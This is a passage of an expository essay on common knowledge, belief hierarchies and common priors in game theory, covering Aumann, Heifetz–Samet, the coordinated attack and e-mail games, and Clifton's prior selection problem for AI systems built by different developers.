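For knowledge, there isn't even a universal space. In *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, Heifetz and Samet (1998) consider models in which each agent has a partition of the worlds, as in Aumann's work. They prove that no such model contains all the others if there are at least two agents and two states of nature, such as the two outcomes of a coin toss.

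Heifetz and Samet's proof measures how complicated the knowledge in a model can get. It starts with the events "heads" and "tails", then adds events such as "A knows that it is heads", then events such as "B knows whether A knows how the coin landed", and so on. After all the finite steps comes a first infinite step, which can use every event so far, and more steps follow it. The *rank* of a model is the number of steps until no new events appear. A mapping that preserves facts and knowledge cannot lead from one model to another of lower rank. Heifetz and Samet construct a model of every rank, so for any proposed universal space, some model has a higher rank and cannot be mapped into it.

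They describe the construction as a story about two drinkers, each with a record of being sober or drunk at every step:

- An agent who is sober at step 0 knows how the coin landed.
- An agent who is sober at step n + 1 knows whether the other was sober at step n.
- Each agent eventually gets drunk and stays drunk for the rest of the finite steps. Call the step at which this begins N.
- An agent who is sober at the first infinite step knows whether the other's N is even or odd.

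The agent cannot tell from what it knows at the finite steps whether the other agent's N is even. It is drunk from some step onwards, so it cannot rule out that the other stayed sober longer. Two worlds can therefore be the same at every finite order of knowledge and differ at the first infinite step.

Suppose that, however large n is, an agent never knows that a number N is even and below n. It may or may not know that N is even, so its knowledge of the bounded statements doesn't determine whether it knows the unbounded one. Countably additive probabilities prevent this, because the probability that N is even and below n must approach the probability that N is even as n grows. *Hierarchies of knowledge* (Heifetz and Samet, 1999) constructs a standard space for each number of steps, finite or infinite, which gives an endless series of larger spaces instead of a single largest one.

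### Agents that can use the analyst's tools

A game theorist who builds a belief model can describe it in first-order logic, and Brandenburger and Keisler see no good reason to deny the players that language. If the players have it, the theorem implies that every model has statements they can think about but cannot assume. Brandenburger and Keisler call this a kind of basic limitation in the analysis of games.

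Holliday and Pacuit (2016), in *Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions*, argue instead that the paradox comes from referring to a belief by a description, such as "the strongest thing Bob believes", and that neither strength nor a second agent is essential. Suppose Ann believes that Bob's strangest belief is that Ann thinks Bob's strangest belief is false. If she thinks it false, then she believes that she does not think it false. If she does not think it false, she knows this, so she concludes that Bob's strangest belief is false. Either way there is a contradiction, provided that Ann is always right about her own beliefs and knows which beliefs she lacks.

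This explains the English sentence well, but it does not undermine the theorem, whose proof assumes nothing about what Ann believes about herself. Another possible response is to change the logic. *Some non-classical approaches to the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox* (Baskent, 2015) offers models that solve the paradox, using either a logic that tolerates contradictions or a set theory in which sets can contain themselves. But neither approach gives the missing belief to players who reason in ordinary logic.

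Roy and Pacuit's *Of what one cannot speak, must one pass over in silence?* challenges the pessimistic reading most directly, in the case of knowledge. They agree that without a universal space, every model seems to build in assumptions about what the agents know of each other. But they argue that whether it does depends on how finely one describes the agents. If the description uses only finite sentences about facts, knowledge and common knowledge, there is a space in which every world of every other model has a counterpart where the same sentences are true. The largest of Heifetz and Samet's models then contain distinctions that no such sentence can express.

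The proof takes every consistent and complete set of sentences as a world. This does not work once the language includes common knowledge, because a set can contain the sentences saying that everyone knows F at each finite level, along with the sentence that F is not common knowledge. No finite part of this set is contradictory, but no world satisfies all of it. The conclusion still holds, because one can instead take one world for each complete set of sentences that is true at some world in some model, and put the models containing these worlds side by side. But the language has no word for "assumes" and cannot express D, so the argument does not answer Brandenburger and Keisler.

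Their theorem does not support Shah's claim either. Suppose Ann's and Bob's beliefs about each other are both well-specified, so that each considers the other's actual memory state possible. Then Ann is not certain that Bob rules out her state, so her state is not in D. Bob considers her state possible, so he does not believe D, let alone assume it. Ann's inability to be certain that Bob assumes D therefore does not deprive her of a true belief, because he does not assume it.

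## Must the set of worlds itself be common knowledge?

In the table of eight worlds, A works out B's beliefs by assigning probabilities to B's memory states and looking up what B would believe in each. To do this, A must know which memory states B can have and what B believes in them. B's belief about A's belief about B depends on the same information, so B must know that A has it, A must know that B knows this, and so on. The table therefore replaces one endless series of beliefs about beliefs but seems to require another series about the table itself.

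### Aumann's defence

Aumann denies that this is an extra assumption. On his account, A can be unsure which block of B's partition contains the actual world, but not what the partition is. A world is a complete description, so it includes a list of the other worlds that B cannot tell apart from it. If A were unsure about that list, the description would be incomplete, and the modeller should split the world into several, one for each possible list. He says the same about priors. He compares the descriptions to a dictionary and says they involve no real knowledge.

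The table of sixteen worlds, in which A is unsure which of two priors B has, came from such a split. But it still assumes, for instance, that B knows A considers the two priors equally likely. If B is unsure of this, the modeller has to split the worlds again.

Aumann accepts that his claim has no formal content. In the model, agents know events, and a partition is not an event, so the model can't express "A knows B's partition". He adds that the agents' choices in the model don't depend on the claim, since each agent uses only its own partition and prior. The claim matters when someone interprets the model, for instance to ask whether a real A could have these beliefs.

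Brandenburger and Dekel proved that the splitting can end if the worlds include the agents' types and coherence is common knowledge. The assumption then loses no generality. B's type is the list of B's beliefs, and a theorem shows that exactly one belief goes with each list, so A has no further fact about B to learn. But this result is about the largest possible set of worlds, so it doesn't help an agent that reasons with a short table.

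For knowledge without probabilities, the defence is weaker. To explain why the agents can take the worlds and partitions as given, Aumann's *Interactive epistemology I* expresses knowledge in sentences, such as "A knows that B knows that it is heads". Each world can then be a complete and consistent list of sentences. *How canonical is the canonical model?* (Heifetz, 1999) shows that these lists do not determine the partitions. Besides the natural partitions, there are as many others that fit all the sentences as there are sets of real numbers. Common knowledge of one particular choice of partitions is therefore a real assumption, though an informal one. With countably additive probabilities, there is no such choice to make when the states of nature form a Polish space, because each coherent hierarchy then corresponds to exactly one belief.

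### A memory state that A has left out

Suppose B's glimpse fails one time in ten, however the coin lands. When it fails, B remembers "no signal" and gives heads probability 0.5. A still uses the table of eight worlds, in which B always remembers heads or tails. If A remembers heads, it gives probability 0.74 to B's probability of heads being 0.8, and 0.26 to it being 0.2. So when B has had no signal, A is certain that B's probability is either 0.8 or 0.2, although it is 0.5.

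A cannot correct this mistake by updating, because updating only removes worlds and B's probability is not 0.5 in any of A's worlds. If B announces that its probability is 0.5, A has no worlds left and the formula gives 0/0. B can still have a well-specified belief about A. If B knows which table A uses, it knows exactly what mistake A is making.

Aumann could correctly reply that A's worlds were incomplete, but A can act on this only if it already suspects that something is missing.

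Dennis allowed the agents to disagree beforehand about the possible memory states, as long as they could combine their sets of worlds into one. The sets in this example combine into one with twelve worlds, and A gives probability zero to the four in which B has no signal. Every order of both agents' beliefs is then definite, but A's belief about B is still not well-specified. Dennis's weaker condition therefore guarantees less than requiring the agents to agree on which memory states have positive probability.

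Other sets are harder to combine. Suppose A's table divides B's memory states into "saw heads" and "did not see heads", while B's table further divides "did not see heads" into "saw tails" and "no signal". A's table does not determine how A would split the probability it gives to "did not see heads" between "saw tails" and "no signal".

A can repair its belief by adding the missing worlds. If it remembers heads, it then gives probability 0.666 to B being at 0.8, 0.234 to B being at 0.2 and 0.1 to B being at 0.5. This second-order belief is well-specified whether or not B knows about the longer table. But if B thinks that A still uses the shorter table, B is wrongly certain that A has ruled out 0.5. Each further order of belief requires the agents to be right about the table at one more level, and only the complete hierarchy requires them to be right at every level.

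### The modeller's view and the agent's own

Aumann describes the model as the view of an outside observer, who doesn't know what the agents have seen or what they will choose. Each agent has to take this view as well. If A remembers heads, its model still has to include the worlds in which it remembers tails, because B may not be able to rule them out.

Liu (2019), in *Two Tales of Epistemic Models*, doubts that agents can always do this. Liu calls a world a *doxastic blindspot* for an agent if there is no situation in which the agent considers it possible. The four worlds in which B has no signal are blindspots for A. A theorist can include them in a model of A, but A cannot recognise them as its own blindspots, because doing so would mean considering them possible.

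Liu also describes a puzzle for some agents without blindspots. Suppose a bell rings whenever a coin lands tails. If A hears the bell, A rules out heads. If the coin lands heads, A does not notice the silence and rules out nothing. Now suppose A knows this about itself. When the coin lands heads, A can reason that it has ruled out nothing, but would have ruled out heads if the coin had landed tails, so the coin must have landed heads. A has then learned the result without any new evidence, and it is no longer true that A rules out nothing.

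Agents with partitions avoid this puzzle, including every agent whose knowledge depends on its memory state as defined earlier. They consider the same worlds possible throughout each block, so reflecting on their own partition doesn't rule out any more worlds. Liu still asks how an agent could learn its own partition, and whether finite beings can comprehend worlds that describe everything everyone knows. They can in the coin example, because A only has to store a few figures. The question is harder when B is as complicated as A, since A may be unable to list B's memory states or check the list for omissions.

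### Coordinated attack

Agents that do not start with a common table could try to agree on one by talking. The *coordinated attack* problem, which is about generals, shows how hard it is to make even one fact common knowledge this way. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) traces the problem's name to a 1978 work by Gray.

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If both attack at once, they win, but if only one attacks, it suffers a catastrophic defeat, so neither general will attack unless he believes that the other will. The generals can communicate only by sending messengers through the enemy camp.

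If one general proposes to attack at dawn, the two generals are in the same position as the sender and receiver on the unreliable line. Each delivered message adds a level of knowledge, but the next level is still missing.

Halpern and Moses's theorem about unreliable messages therefore applies, and no number of deliveries can make the plan common knowledge. The argument runs backwards from the last delivery:

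1. Take a history in which k messages arrive, and consider the last of them.
2. Its sender receives nothing afterwards. He therefore has the same memory as in a history where the enemy catches this messenger and every later one.
3. Since he cannot tell the two histories apart, they belong to the same block of the meet, and the same facts are common knowledge in both.
4. Repeating this k times leads to a history in which no message arrives. Whatever is common knowledge after k deliveries would therefore have been common knowledge without any.

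This would not stop the generals if they could attack without common knowledge. Lederman sets out the argument that they cannot. It has three assumptions: a general attacks only if he believes the other will, a general who attacks believes he is attacking, and the generals commonly believe the first two assumptions. If both attack, each believes that both are attacking. Each also believes that the other meets the same conditions, and so believes that the other believes that both are attacking. The same reasoning applies at every further level, so they commonly believe that both are attacking.

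Together, the two arguments imply that the generals never attack, however many messages get through. Lederman finds this absurd and imagines the generals explaining to their queen that seventeen messages were not enough.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's electronic mail game gives a similar problem exact probabilities and payoffs. The payoffs here come from a later variant that Lederman uses. Someone tosses a fair coin, and A and B each choose to play safe or take a risk. An agent that plays safe gets 0. If the coin lands heads and both take the risk, each gets 1. An agent that takes the risk loses 2 if the coin lands tails or the other agent plays safe.

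Only A sees the coin. If it lands heads, A's computer sends the first message, and the automatic confirmations described earlier follow until a message gets lost, as one in ten does. Each agent sees only its own computer's count of messages sent. The first few worlds are:

| Coin | Sent by A's computer | Sent by B's computer | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| tails | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| heads | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
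| heads | 1 | 1 | 0.045 |
| heads | 2 | 1 | 0.0405 |
| heads | 2 | 2 | 0.03645 |

If the coin is heads and the other agent takes the risk with probability x, taking the risk is worth x − 2(1 − x) on average. This is positive only if x is more than 2/3. The following argument shows that neither agent ever takes the risk:

1. If A's computer has sent nothing, A knows that the coin is tails and plays safe.
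2. If B's computer has sent nothing, B gives probability 0.5 ÷ 0.55 = 10/11 to tails. Even if A were sure to take the risk on heads, B would expect 1/11 − 20/11 = −19/11 from taking it. B plays safe.
3. If A's computer has sent one message, A gives probability 0.05 ÷ 0.095 = 10/19 to the message having got lost. In that case B plays safe, by step 2. Even if B were sure to take the risk otherwise, A would expect 9/19 − 20/19 = −11/19. A plays safe.
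4. If B's computer has sent one message, B gives probability 10/19 to that message having got lost, in which case A plays safe by step 3. The calculation is the same, so B plays safe.
5. The same reasoning applies to every higher number of messages.

More reliable computers would not help, because whatever the error rate, an agent that has sent a message and received no reply thinks its own message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply. Even if only one message in a million gets lost, an agent can expect at most about −1/2 from taking the risk in steps 3 to 5.

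Rubinstein thought this result highly counterintuitive. Lederman points to experiments with closely related games, in which people often take the risk after only a few messages.

### Belief that is nearly common

In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced knowledge with p-belief. As the coin example showed, an event can be common p-belief even though the agents are never certain of it. Common p-belief can be enough for agents to coordinate, as in a version of the game without automatic replies.

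Suppose A's computer sends one message if the coin is heads, and B's never answers. A takes the risk if the coin is heads, and B takes it if the message arrives. On heads, A's expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is better than playing safe. If B gets the message, B is certain that A will take the risk and expects a payoff of 1. If B doesn't get it, B thinks the coin is probably tails and plays safe. When the message arrives, B is certain that it has arrived and A assigns probability 0.9 to its arrival, so heads is common 0.9-belief, which is above the 2/3 needed to take the risk.

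The automatic replies add levels of knowledge but reduce the strength of this common belief from 0.9 to less than the gamble requires. In every world where the coin is heads, one of the agents gives probability of at most 9/19 to the exchange having got as far as it has. Suppose p is above 9/19, and take an event that both agents p-believe whenever it happens. If the event includes a heads world, it must also include the world with one fewer message, and so on back to tails. Heads is therefore never common p-belief for p above 9/19, or about 0.47, however many confirmations arrive.

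The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Monderer and Samet also found an approximate equilibrium for the game with replies, in which the agents follow the rule from the version without replies and ignore the confirmations. If no confirmation comes, A would gain 11/19, or about 0.58, by breaking the rule and playing safe. This happens with probability 0.095, so before the toss A expects to gain only 0.055 from planning to do so. The rule is therefore nearly optimal in advance, but A has a strong reason to break it if no confirmation arrives.

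### Must rationality be common knowledge?

Lederman instead rejects an assumption behind the induction. In step 2, B has to be certain that A is rational. In step 3, A has to be certain that B is rational and that B is certain that A is rational. Each later step needs another level of certainty, so the full result requires common certainty of rationality.

His alternative model adds an irrational type of A, which takes the risk whenever its computer has sent at least one message. After one message this type expects to lose 11/19. One rational type of B gives probability 0.6 to facing it, and 0.4 to facing a rational A that takes the risk only after two messages. If B's computer has sent one message, this B gives A's taking the risk a probability of

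0.6 + 0.4 × 9/19 = 15/19.

This is about 0.79, so B expects 7/19 from the risk and rationally takes it. The rational type of A, which gives probability 0.6 to facing this B, can rationally take the risk after two messages. A second rational type of B, which is certain of facing the rational A, can do the same. When this second type meets the rational A, both are rational and certain that the other is rational, but they have no common certainty of it. Lederman shows that one can extend the model to any finite number of levels.

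He gives a similar solution to the coordinated attack problem. The generals have never met, and each thinks the other might be a fanatic who will attack regardless, or might suspect him of being one. Two rational generals can then attack without common belief that they will.

The paradox returns if we stipulate that the generals have common belief in their own rationality. Lederman accepts that such generals could not attack, but replies that our intuition is about what would be sensible for rational people in general, who need not have common belief that they are rational. He compares assuming common knowledge of rationality to treating objects as points in physics, which simplifies the mathematics and usually does no harm. He adds that models in which people reason only a few steps fit the experiments better than models that assume common knowledge of rationality.

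This is a good explanation of how people coordinate. It is less reassuring about ideal agents, because their success would then depend on doubts about each other's rationality, or doubts about such doubts. In these games, agents that learned more about each other's rationality could do worse.

### Does common knowledge ever occur?

In *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017), Lederman argues that even information that is out in the open between people is not common knowledge. In his example, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice and Bob are both looking at a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. It seems to be common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. But eyesight is imprecise, so for all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it does, then for all he knows it looks 298 cm tall to her, and so on down to 100 cm.

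Replacing knowledge with p-belief does not automatically avoid this argument. Suppose that all heights are equally likely beforehand and that errors in both directions are equally likely. If the mast looks 200 cm tall to someone, they think there is an even chance that it looks shorter to the other person. The same is true at every other height, so, as in the e-mail game, there can be no common p-belief with p above about one half.

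Immerman replied in 2021 that people often know of gaps in the possible values. If Alice and Bob knew that someone had stolen every boat with a mast between 100 and 300 cm tall, the chain could not pass through those heights. The eight-world table has such gaps, because B's memory is either "heads" or "tails", with nothing in between. In that example, a public screen creates common knowledge as long as the screen isn't faulty in any possible world.

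Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, argues that there is always some chance of a fault. Common knowledge requires certainty that it has been achieved, so the slightest doubt destroys it, and nobody is ever certain that everyone was paying attention. Doubt about timing is enough to prevent common knowledge. If a message is sure to arrive within a second but neither side can tell how long it took, each further round of "she knows that he knows" takes up to another second, so the agents never complete the infinitely many rounds required.

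Demski also thinks that common knowledge matters less for coordination than people suppose. Say that in the generals' problem a joint attack is worth 1, a failure to coordinate costs 2, and one message in a hundred gets lost. A general who announces an attack and then attacks expects 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97, if the other attacks on receiving the message. Common knowledge can even do harm, as in one of Demski's examples, where two players each name an amount from $0 to $100. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named it gets an extra $10, unless they tie. Players with common knowledge of each other's rationality keep undercutting each other until both name $0, while players who are less sure of each other can do much better. Demski suggests common p-belief as a replacement, but also thinks that people often coordinate simply by predicting each other from past behaviour.

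Several readers objected. One pointed out that the original generals' problem asks for a method that *guarantees* coordination, so a method that works 99 times in 100 does not solve it. Demski agreed, and said the disagreement came from the difference between designing an algorithm and making a rational decision. Halpern and Moses's theorem therefore still holds, but it does not show that the generals should stay in camp. Another reader argued that if agents do worse when they know more, the fault probably lies in the theory of rationality. The same reader added that failures of common belief are a real nuisance in daily life. For example, two friends who each say "I'll go if you go" may never leave home, although either could settle the matter by saying "I'm going".

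A third reader proposed that the players in the e-mail game stop counting after, say, five messages. This works with the numbers above, because if A cannot tell five messages from any higher number, then once it reaches five it gives probability 0.9 to B having reached five too, and both can take the risk from there. Demski objected that any stopping point seems arbitrary. B also has to know where A stops, and A has to know that B knows. As another reader noted, the agents then seem to need common knowledge that they will think in this limited way. Common p-belief would be enough for the gamble, but the agents would still need some shared view of how each other's memory works before they exchanged any messages.

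## What happens when the two agents start from different priors?

Two agents can agree about which worlds are possible and still disagree about how likely each one is. Their beliefs about each other are still well defined in that case, as the eight-world example showed. According to Dennis, a shared prior makes much of the hierarchy collapse.

He did not explain how, but the example with eight worlds suggests an answer. With a common prior, one list of eight probabilities determines every order of belief. If the priors differ, each agent has its own list, and an agent unsure of the other's list also needs probabilities for the lists the other might have, for what the other believes about the first agent's list, and so on.

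The agents' average estimates of each other's probabilities also converge. Suppose that both priors are 0.5 and A remembers heads, so A's own probability of heads is 0.9. On average, A expects B's probability to be 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.64. A expects B to expect A's to be about 0.59, and at the next level the figure is about 0.53. The series approaches 0.5, the shared prior, whatever the agents remember. If B's prior is 0.6 and A's stays at 0.5, the averages that end with B's probability approach about 0.58, while those that end with A's approach about 0.55. *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* (Hellman, 2012) describes a general test that Dov Samet discovered. By this test, a common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, it is common knowledge that all such series settle on the same value.

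Different priors don't always lead to lasting disagreement. A and B's priors differ only over the coin, so if a public screen shows how it landed, their beliefs will be the same as if they had shared a prior.

### The agreement theorem

Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents have the same prior p, and their current probabilities for an event E are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the partition model.

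1. Let M be the block of the meet that contains the actual world. M consists of whole blocks of A's partition, and also of whole blocks of B's.
2. A's probability for E is common knowledge, so it is the same number, q, in all of A's blocks within M.
3. For each of these blocks H, p(E and H) = q × p(H). Adding up the blocks gives p(E and M) = q × p(M), so q = p(E and M) ÷ p(M).
4. The same calculation with B's blocks gives the same fraction, so B's probability is also q.

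Step 4 fails when the agents have different priors. If A's prior is α and B's is β, then A's probability for E is α(E and M) ÷ α(M) and B's is β(E and M) ÷ β(M), and these can differ.

For example, suppose A remembers heads and B remembers tails. They know each other's priors, and each announces its probability of heads, which reveals what it remembers. Only worlds 2 and 6 remain possible. If both agents have a prior of 0.5 for heads, both give heads a probability of 0.09 ÷ 0.13, or about 0.69. If B's prior is 0.6 instead, B gets 0.108 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.77, while A still gets 0.69. Both figures are common knowledge, and neither agent has anything left to learn from the other. B's odds on heads are still one and a half times A's, as they were before the toss.

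The theorem does not require the agents to pool their evidence. With the common prior and no announcements, each agent assigns probability 0.74 to the other remembering the same side as it does, whichever side that is. It is therefore common knowledge that both assign 0.74, even though they could find out for certain by comparing memories.

In the example with different priors, the agents would also bet with each other. If a ticket pays 1 on heads and costs 0.73, B wants to buy it and A wants to sell it, even though each knows exactly why the other accepts. Economists have proved "no-trade" theorems that rule out such bets under a common prior. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, counts these theorems against the common prior assumption, because people do trade financial assets and their willingness to trade reflects disagreement about what the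 assets are worth.

Small departures from the theorem's conditions have limited effects. Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, proves that if the two probabilities are common p-belief instead of common knowledge, they can differ by at most 1 − p. Hellman defines δ as the distance between the agents' beliefs and the nearest beliefs with a common prior. If a bet's stakes are at most 1, it cannot be common knowledge that both agents expect to gain more than δ from it, and δ can only shrink as they learn more. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the claim, which economists sometimes use to defend common priors, that anything could happen without them.

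### Should rational agents share a prior?

Harsanyi thought that rational agents should start from the same prior. He argued that two perfectly rational people with the same information have no basis for disagreeing. Economists call this view the *Harsanyi doctrine*. It was also convenient for him, because it turns a game with private information into an ordinary game in which chance moves first. Aumann agreed that differences in probabilities should come only from differences in information.

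The doctrine is most plausible for lotteries and events that repeat many times, though Hédoin notes that even there two people may disagree about whether the lottery is fair. It is harder to defend for events that depend on other people. Suppose there were accepted criteria for choosing a rational prior. Ann's best forecast of Bob depends on the prior Bob actually uses, so she should apply the criteria only if she expects him to apply them too, and she can't learn whether he will from the criteria themselves.

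In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let people have their own tastes but not their own probabilities, when Leonard Savage's theory derives both from the individual's preferences. If different priors can explain any behaviour, so can different tastes, which economists accept. Morris also suggests that everyday life counts against a common prior, because it would make public disagreement impossible, yet apparently rational people often disagree in public.

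Aumann claimed that Bayesian players who share a prior must be in a correlated equilibrium. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Faruk Gul objects to the assumption of a shared prior under two readings of Aumann's model. If there was an earlier time when the players had not yet learned anything, the prior describes their real beliefs at that time, but Bayesian principles give no reason why those beliefs should have been the same. If there was no such time, the possible worlds are just a way to write down the players' present belief hierarchies. Gul argues that a prior then has no meaning, so neither does the assumption that the players share one.

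Aumann replied in 1998 that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. He proved that if agents with the same information always have the same probabilities, and they update by the usual rule, then they have a common prior. Hédoin objects that the first condition essentially restates the common prior assumption. The objection seems right. The proof shows what the assumption amounts to, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks that equally informed people can reasonably differ.

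Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, have a better answer to the charge of meaninglessness. They use an example of Gul's in which A knows whether it is raining and B does not. B's probability of rain is either 0.4 or 0.5, and A thinks these are equally likely, whether or not it is raining. All of this is common knowledge. The table shows what a certain contract pays in each of the four worlds:

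| | B gives rain 0.4 | B gives rain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0.22 |
| No rain | 0.20 | 0.02 |

A expects the contract to pay 0.11 on average, whichever row A is in. B expects 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 in the left column and 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.12 in the right. So it is common knowledge that B values the contract more than A does. No common prior could produce these beliefs. To match A's beliefs, a common prior would have to make the two worlds in each row equally likely. Rain would then have the same probability in both columns, but B gives it probability 0.4 in the left column and 0.5 in the right.

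Aumann's theorem does not reveal this disagreement, because the agents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge only when the event is certain. Bonanno and Nehring therefore extend "agreeing to disagree" from probabilities to other aspects of belief, such as the expected value of a contract. They prove that two agents' beliefs fit a common prior, in a slightly weakened sense, if and only if the agents never agree to disagree about any such aspect. This gives the common prior assumption a meaning that involves only the agents' present beliefs. Their theorem does not settle whether rationality requires the assumption.

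How restrictive the common prior assumption is depends on which worlds each agent can tell apart. In the rain example, one can move from world to world through A's and B's blocks in turn and return to the start without retracing a step. The agents' beliefs must therefore be consistent around this loop to fit a common prior. Hellman and Samet prove that in finite models like this one, an arbitrarily small change in the agents' beliefs can leave them without a common prior. If the blocks connect the worlds without forming a loop, any beliefs fit some common prior.

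Hanson (2006) argues for common priors by asking where priors come from. An agent can consistently favour its own prior only if it thinks that its prior would have been different only if the chances of events had been different, and that variations in the other agents' priors are unrelated to those chances. If two agents both think this, they disagree about the origins of their priors. So agents who agree enough about those origins must have the same prior. This makes a common prior more plausible for agents who can examine how they acquired their priors, but they could still disagree about those origins.

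### A common prior does not guarantee agreement

Lederman shows in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that the proof of the agreement theorem needs more than a common prior, which everyone in this debate so far has treated as the theorem's only demanding condition. It must also be common knowledge between the agents which prior they share, that they both update on it correctly, that they update only on truths, and that when they know something, they know that they know it. For agents whose memory states determine what they know, as in the partition model, the last two conditions hold automatically, but the first two do not.

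One of his examples has six worlds, numbered 1 to 6, and two agents called Evens and Odds:

- Evens always has a prior of 1/6 for each world, and learns whether the actual world is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}.
- Odds learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}.
- In worlds 1 to 3, Odds has the same prior as Evens. In worlds 4 to 6, Odds has a different prior, with 4/9 for world 5 and 1/9 for each of the others.

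Evens always gives probability 1/2 to the event that the world's number is even. In worlds 1 to 3, Odds gives it 1/3, because one of three equally likely worlds is even. In worlds 4 to 6, Odds gives it 2/9 ÷ 6/9, which is also 1/3. Both probabilities are therefore common knowledge. The agents have different priors, and they knowingly disagree even though both have updated correctly.

They can do so because they lack common knowledge that their priors match. In world 1, Odds knows that the priors match but cannot rule out world 3. In world 3, Evens cannot rule out world 4, where the priors differ.

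In another example, it is common knowledge that Leo and Ulrich share a prior, but not which prior they share. It is also common knowledge that Leo gives an event probability 2/3 and Ulrich gives it 1/2. Lederman adds that the agents can know what the prior is, know that they both know it, and so on for any finite number of levels, and still disagree.

This weakens the argument from public disagreement. Two scientists who have read each other's work for decades may share a prior and still disagree, because at some level of reasoning about each other's knowledge, neither is sure of the other's prior. It also limits the collapse that Dennis described. A common prior lets A skip reasoning about B's prior only if A knows that they share it, B knows that A knows, and so on. So giving two machines the same prior would not be enough to make them agree.

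### Conflict between AI systems with different priors

Game theorists usually assume that agents have a common prior over one another's private information. In an April 2020 post, Clifton says there is no reason to expect this of AI systems built by different developers unless those developers coordinate. Many priors are reasonable, especially when a system's "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network, and it is hard to learn about another agent's private information by watching it. He calls the task of settling on one prior the *prior selection problem*.

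In his example, an agent called Threatener demands resources from another called Target and threatens to do something terrible if Target refuses. Threatener may or may not have committed itself to carrying out the threat. Two probabilities matter:

- Target's probability that Threatener is committed
- what Threatener thinks that probability is

Clifton states the result in symbols, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose Target loses 30 if it gives in, 100 if it refuses and Threatener carries out the threat, and nothing if it refuses an uncommitted Threatener. Target should give in if the probability it assigns to Threatener being committed is above 30 ÷ 100 = 0.3. A Threatener that can commit does so only if it thinks Target will give in, and so only if it thinks Target's probability is above 0.3.

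Suppose Threatener thinks that Target's probability is 0.5 when it is really 0.2. Threatener commits itself and makes the threat. Target expects to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20 by refusing and would lose 30 by giving in, so it refuses. Threatener then carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If they had agreed on 0.2, Threatener would not have made the threat. If they had agreed on 0.5, Target would have given in. In general, Threatener carries out the threat exactly when Target's probability is below the cut-off, here 0.3, but Threatener thinks it is above.

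The example assumes that hearing the threat does not change Target's probability, which would be true if uncommitted Threateners made the threat as readily as committed ones. The danger in the example comes from a mistake about the other agent's prior. Different priors are harmless here if the agents know about them, since a Threatener that knew Target's probability was 0.2 would not have made the threat.

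Clifton lists three remedies. The developers could build a single agent together. They could jointly choose a set of agents that are in equilibrium and produce a good outcome by some agreed standard. Or they could agree only on procedures for choosing an equilibrium and a common prior, and have their agents use these when the stakes are high.

Averaging the agents' reported probabilities would work poorly because they have reasons to lie. If Threatener reports 0.5 and Target reports 0.2, the average is 0.35 and Target has to give in. By reporting 0 instead, Target lowers the average to 0.25 and deters the threat. Clifton suggests that the developers agree on a measure of how badly a probability fits the data that both agents have seen, and that the agents use whichever probability fits best. For instance, if the measure is squared error and 40 of 100 similar agents were committed, both would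 use 0.4. Neither could change this figure by misreporting its beliefs. With the costs above, however, Target would have to give in, so the procedure prevents the threat from being carried out but does not prevent extortion.

He leaves open how the agents would decide when to use such a procedure. He also notes that agents might differ in more than their priors, since they might model their interaction as entirely different games and so lack even a shared set of worlds.

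### Is the problem really about priors?

In the comments, Shah argued that choosing priors and equilibria is only part of the broader problem he had raised, which is that an agent doesn't know its partner. If developers could coordinate well enough to remove that ignorance, he said, they might as well deploy one agent instead of two. He also worried that talk of priors and equilibria encourages solutions that work only for optimal agents, and he saw little use for the formalism in a post that proved no theorems with it. The one benefit he granted was that it shows people who trust Bayesian reasoning that formalising the problem does not remove it.

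Clifton replied that this was a major benefit he had in mind. He agreed that the trouble comes from not knowing one's partner, but pointed out that developers, unusually, can coordinate in advance on the most important facts about their agents. He had some sympathy with the doubt about whether theorems would be useful, though he expected the formalism to help people find practical methods. He also knew of no good definition of "optimal" that does not depend on what the other players do, which is why an equilibrium has to be selected. Another commenter added that developers may be able to agree on only a few things beforehand, and that agents can know a lot about each other and still fail to coordinate.

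The threat example supports Shah's diagnosis, since the harm comes from Threatener's ignorance of Target. But Clifton's description is more useful to a developer, because two companies could write down a rule for turning shared data into a probability, while "know your partner" gives them nothing specific to agree on.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Agents may not correct their mistakes even if they watch each other for a long time. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) explains why. A model of another agent is *unidentifiable* if a rival model predicts exactly the same observations, so no amount of data from that setting can distinguish them.

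His example is the ultimatum game, in which a Proposer offers a share of some money to a Responder. If the Responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. Suppose the Responder regards any share below 0.4 as unfair and often rejects such offers. It may dislike unfairness for its own sake, or want a reputation for toughness that will bring better offers later.

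Let F be how much the Responder dislikes accepting an unfair share, and let I be how much it expects to gain later by rejecting one. It accepts an unfair share s if s − F is greater than I, and therefore if s is greater than F + I. Clifton compares two models:

| Model | F | I | Accepts in ordinary play | Accepts if there is no later play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes unfairness | 0.15 | 0.05 | above 0.20 | above 0.15 |
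| Wants a reputation | 0.05 | 0.15 | above 0.20 | above 0.05 |

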